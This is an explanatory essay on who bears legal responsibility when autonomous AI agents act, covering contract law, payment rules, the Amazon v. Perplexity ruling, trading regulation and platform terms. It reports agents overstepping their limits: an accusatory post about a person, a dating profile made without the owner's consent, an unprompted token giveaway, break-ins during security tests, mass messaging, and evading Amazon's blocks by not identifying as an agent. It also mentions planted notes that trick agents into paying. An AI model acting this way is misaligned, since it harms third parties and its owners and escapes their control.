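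Someone who writes a malicious skill has no comparable defence, because they meant to deceive. The owner who installed it without checking may also have been careless. Someone whose skill contains an honest mistake is in a position closer to the developer's. A platform may share the fault if it invites agents in and lets them act for people who haven't agreed, as the dating site MoltMatch apparently did. The blame on a stranger who prompts the act depends largely on whether they lied. Asking an agent for money is no worse than asking a person, but posing as the agent's owner is fraud or something close to it.

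These replies weaken the claim that the owner alone is responsible, but they don't excuse the owner, because several people can be at fault for the same harm. It may still be fair for an injured outsider to claim from the owner first and leave the owner to recover the money from whoever wrote the skill, since the outsider can't find out which part of the system failed. But this works only if the outsider can identify the owner, and Shambaugh still had only an anonymous statement from the person whose agent had attacked him.

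### Contracts that agents make in the United States

American contract law has had rules for automated purchases since 1999, when a national body of lawyers drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

Section 14 covers "electronic agents", a term broad enough to include a simple ordering program. In the Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Section 14*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program can also form one with a person. An owner therefore can't escape a purchase just because nobody approved it.

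The drafters wrote in their official comments that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. They regarded an electronic agent as a tool, and said that a person who uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. They also foresaw that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

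Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist. Ordinary contract law determines the contract's terms and what happens when one side has made a mistake. UETA also has its own rule on errors, which protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's agent. If a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering from a shop's agent, and the agent offers no chance to correct the number, the customer can cancel by acting promptly and returning the goods. The rule doesn't protect an owner whose own agent orders too much. If Mona's café had been in Massachusetts instead of Stockholm, its owner would have needed some other ground for returning the 6,000 napkins.

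In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. The award was under 1,000 Canadian dollars and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but a business whose AI support agent promises a refund should expect a similar ruling.

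### Who bears the loss when an agent pays

A contract determines what the owner owes the seller. But in the US, whether the owner can get money back from a bank depends on how the agent paid.

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a thief uses a stolen card or password, a consumer who reports the theft within two business days of discovering it normally loses at most $50. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it and hasn't told the bank that this person may no longer use the account. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents and concludes that an owner who hands over credentials is responsible even when the agent goes beyond what the owner intended.

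The owner loses whether the agent is treated as a person or as a tool. The exception refers to a person, and an agent isn't one, so the exception might not apply. But if the agent is merely a tool, the owner made the transfer, and a consumer's own transfer isn't unauthorised either.

| How the agent pays | US rule | Who normally bears the loss if the agent exceeds its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer bank account | Regulation E | The owner, until the bank learns that the agent may no longer pay |
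| Consumer credit card | Regulation Z | The owner, or in practice the merchant if the owner did not accept the goods or they did not arrive as agreed |
| Wire transfer or business payment | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The customer, if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith |
| Crypto wallet whose key the owner holds | No bank to claim from | The owner, unless the recipient returns the tokens |

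Some lawyers find the position less clear. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E. The hardest cases will probably involve an outsider. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* count a payment as unauthorised if someone makes it with credentials they stole or obtained by fraud. That covers a thief who copies a bank password from an agent's files. It may not cover a thief who plants a false note that leads the agent to pay, because the thief never has the password and the agent uses credentials its owner gave it willingly. The bureau wrote its answer in 2021, before this could happen to many people, and the two owners could end up with very different losses from equally dishonest acts.

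Disputes between an owner and the company that provides the agent are even less settled. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as its user specified, but leaves only one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user didn't say that the layover had to be long enough to make the connection, because people don't usually think to say that. A court would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

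Brokers have tried to settle this question in their terms. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) examined the disclosures of five trading platforms and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood's customers assume all risk for trades by the agents they connect, and Robinhood states that it doesn't control, supervise or audit those agents. SIPC, which protects customers of US brokerages, covers up to $500,000 in missing assets if a broker fails, but it doesn't cover losses from bad trades.

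Robinhood's reasoning is fair for an outside agent that the customer picked. It is much less persuasive for the agents Robinhood launched in September, after Finder's review, because Robinhood offers the models and builds the connection to the market. A customer who loses money through a fault in that connection could reasonably argue that Robinhood made the choice that mattered.

### What a court decided about Amazon and Perplexity

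In 2026, a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity produced an important ruling on who is acting when an AI agent acts. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can find and buy goods. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet's assistant did neither, and Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. In March, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts.

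On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, lifted that order. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The Comet browser runs on the user's computer and communicates with Amazon directly. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about what to do on the page but never contact Amazon's servers. The law concerns access by a person, and the assistant is, in the court's words, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On this reasoning, the user is the one who gains access to Amazon, not Perplexity or the assistant.

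The judges decided only what "access" means in this statute and its Californian counterpart. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as for a tort (a civil wrong like negligence). The case has gone back to the district court. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court turned down a further request from Amazon on 10 September.

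The same reasoning would fit OpenClaw even better, because it runs on the owner's machine and the OpenClaw Foundation's servers are not involved in the agent's actions. The model provider is in roughly Perplexity's position, since it receives the prompt and returns the tool calls. If courts followed the ruling, they would normally treat the owner as the person who accessed a website the agent visited.

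The ruling may still leave owners open to legal claims. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which the court confirms that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. He asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users instead. The judges read the statute narrowly partly to avoid exposing users to criminal liability, but a claim for breach of contract doesn't require a crime.

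The ruling also fits unattended action less well than ordinary shopping. A Comet user tells the assistant to find an item, so the user can naturally be regarded as the one visiting the shop. Nobody gives such an order when a heartbeat activates an agent and it signs in to a site its owner has never heard of. Wilson Sonsini stresses that the decision depended on how this particular tool works, so a court could reach a different result for an agent that acts more independently. HaystackID, an e-discovery company, points out that the evidence may be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems, so proving who started an action could be difficult.

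Fault is harder still to prove if a law requires intent. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) discusses two incidents from that summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems during security tests. Lawyers mostly doubted that either company had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, partly because it requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. Techdirt also cites Robert Morris, who was convicted under the same law after his 1988 program spread across the early internet and did far more damage than he expected. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers. An agent's owner who only wanted it to make a booking has no such intent, though they may still have been negligent.

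### Duties on automated trading

The rules on automated trading mostly bind firms. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. An agent that trades for a private person through such a broker therefore faces a limit that neither the model nor the owner can remove. The limit is loose because it is meant to protect the broker and the market, so it would allow an unwise $5,000 purchase made with the customer's own money.

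FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the SEC, has said the most about agents. The law firm Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) reports that FINRA published its observations on 27 January and listed agents exceeding their intended authority as a risk. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a human, how to track the agent's decisions and how to restrict it. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that its observations create no new requirements. Existing rules apply to member firms whatever technology they use.

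In December 2024, staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives, likewise reminded the firms it regulates that their existing duties cover AI. Earlier that year, SEC staff and other regulators warned investors about promoters who claim that an AI trading system can't lose. That warning doesn't address an agent that trades badly without any fraud.

In the EU, the MiFID II directive defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order, with little or no human intervention. This definition fits an unattended agent quite well. Article 17 requires investment firms that trade this way to have effective risk controls, set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders and notify the authorities. But someone who trades their own savings through a broker generally isn't an investment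 firm, so these duties don't apply to them. For firms, the European Securities and Markets Authority stated in May 2024 that management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

Bans on market manipulation in the United States and Europe apply to everyone, including private owners of agents. American law usually requires proof of intent or recklessness, which would again be hard to show if an agent devised the scheme and its owner never looked at what it was doing. An agent that only loses its owner's money breaks none of these rules.

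This gap is defensible because a firm's faulty program can harm its customers or a whole market, while a private person mainly risks their own money. The case is weaker if private agents rush into the same trade, as they did with FEET, because no single owner would be large enough to regulate.

According to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, an EU Digital Fairness Act proposed on 11 November 2026 would cover consumer contracts made by AI agents. It would require settings that let consumers control the agent, require disclosure of conflicts of interest, and allow fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and Council have yet to consider the proposal.

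### China's restrictions and subsidies

China acted earlier and more directly, but it too focused mainly on institutions. In March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Some employees also could not use it on personal phones connected to the company's network. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices required only prior approval, and several required staff to report existing installations for checks and possible removal.

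Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources for these notices, and the ministry and commission it asked did not immediately reply. But official warnings did appear in public. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines, and the central bank separately warned about AI in finance.

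Meanwhile, local governments from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to start-ups that built on OpenClaw, and Tencent and other large companies were releasing their own versions. The notices protected the data of banks and ministries, while the subsidies supported an industry whose customers would mostly be elsewhere, so the two policies conflict less than they appear to. Neither policy settles who pays when a private person's agent makes a mistake.

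### What platforms allow

For most owners, a platform's terms will matter sooner than any statute, because the platform can close an account without going to court. These terms vary widely between platforms.

Telegram provides official bot accounts, which can't message people who haven't contacted them first. WhatsApp's terms have long prohibited automated and bulk messages from ordinary accounts, and LinkedIn's user agreement bans bots that send messages or add contacts. An OpenClaw agent that answers strangers can therefore be legitimate on Telegram but put its owner's account at risk on LinkedIn.

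Payment networks have begun to regulate the companies behind agents. According to Goodwin, Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records of each transaction. A provider that complies should avoid the network's fines but could still face a claim from its own customer. Chargeflow dates the latest version of Visa's requirements to 24 October 2026 and notes that this version has no separate rules for disputes over agents' purchases.

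Brokers and exchanges rely more on controls in the account itself. Robinhood keeps a connected agent's money separate, notifies the customer of each trade and, according to Finder, can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. A model provider can refuse a request or close an account, but it sees only the text that the harness sends, so it may not be able to tell whether the owner ordered a message.

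Enforcement is difficult when an agent uses its owner's browser, because a website receives much the same traffic as if the owner were clicking. Amazon tried technical blocks and a formal demand before it sued, and Comet got around the blocks by not identifying itself. A platform that can't recognise agents can only react to behaviour, such as a burst of messages. Bloomberg mentions a user who reported that OpenClaw had sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage. A platform would suspend the owner's account for this, whoever was at fault.

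### One message and one transfer

If the agent that created a dating profile for Jack Luo without telling him had also messaged a stranger there, the message would probably not bind anyone. The profile did offer to build a custom AI tool, but a court is unlikely to treat a line in a dating profile as a serious commercial offer. The recipient would bear any loss, such as wasted time or embarrassment, and would be unlikely to get compensation. Someone harmed by a false and damaging accusation would have a better chance. In the US, a private person who sues over such an accusation generally has to prove at least negligence, and an owner who told an agent to publish without review, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, would struggle to show that they had taken care.

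Lobstar Wilde gave its whole token holding to a stranger. The transfer took effect at once, and no bank or broker backed it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) wouldn't settle the matter, because it covers business, commercial and governmental dealings, and this was a gift. American courts sometimes order people to return property received by mistake, so the recipient's right to keep the tokens wasn't certain. But a court would first have to decide whose mistake counted, because Nik Pash, the agent's owner, had no belief about the transfer that could have been mistaken.

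In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar problem, in which a trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange Quoine. The judges looked at what the programmer had known and believed, because the program could only follow the rules he had written, and ruled that Quoine had not been entitled to cancel the trades. That approach is much less useful for a language model, whose owner can't know beforehand what it will do.

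| | Message to a stranger on a dating site | Lobstar Wilde's transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Probably nobody | The owner in practice, unless a court orders the tokens returned |
| Who bears the loss? | The recipient | The owner |
| Who is at fault? | The owner, for a vague instruction, and perhaps the site, for not checking that Luo had agreed | Mainly the owner, for setting no cap, and the stranger too if his story was a lie |

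The argument that the owner is responsible for everything the agent does is therefore easiest to accept for the transfer, but it changes little there because Pash risked and lost tokens he hadn't paid for. It matters more for the message, because the recipient never agreed to deal with an agent and had no way to limit it. Yet the recipient gets the least help from the law, since the harm is usually too small to sue over and the owner may be impossible to find.
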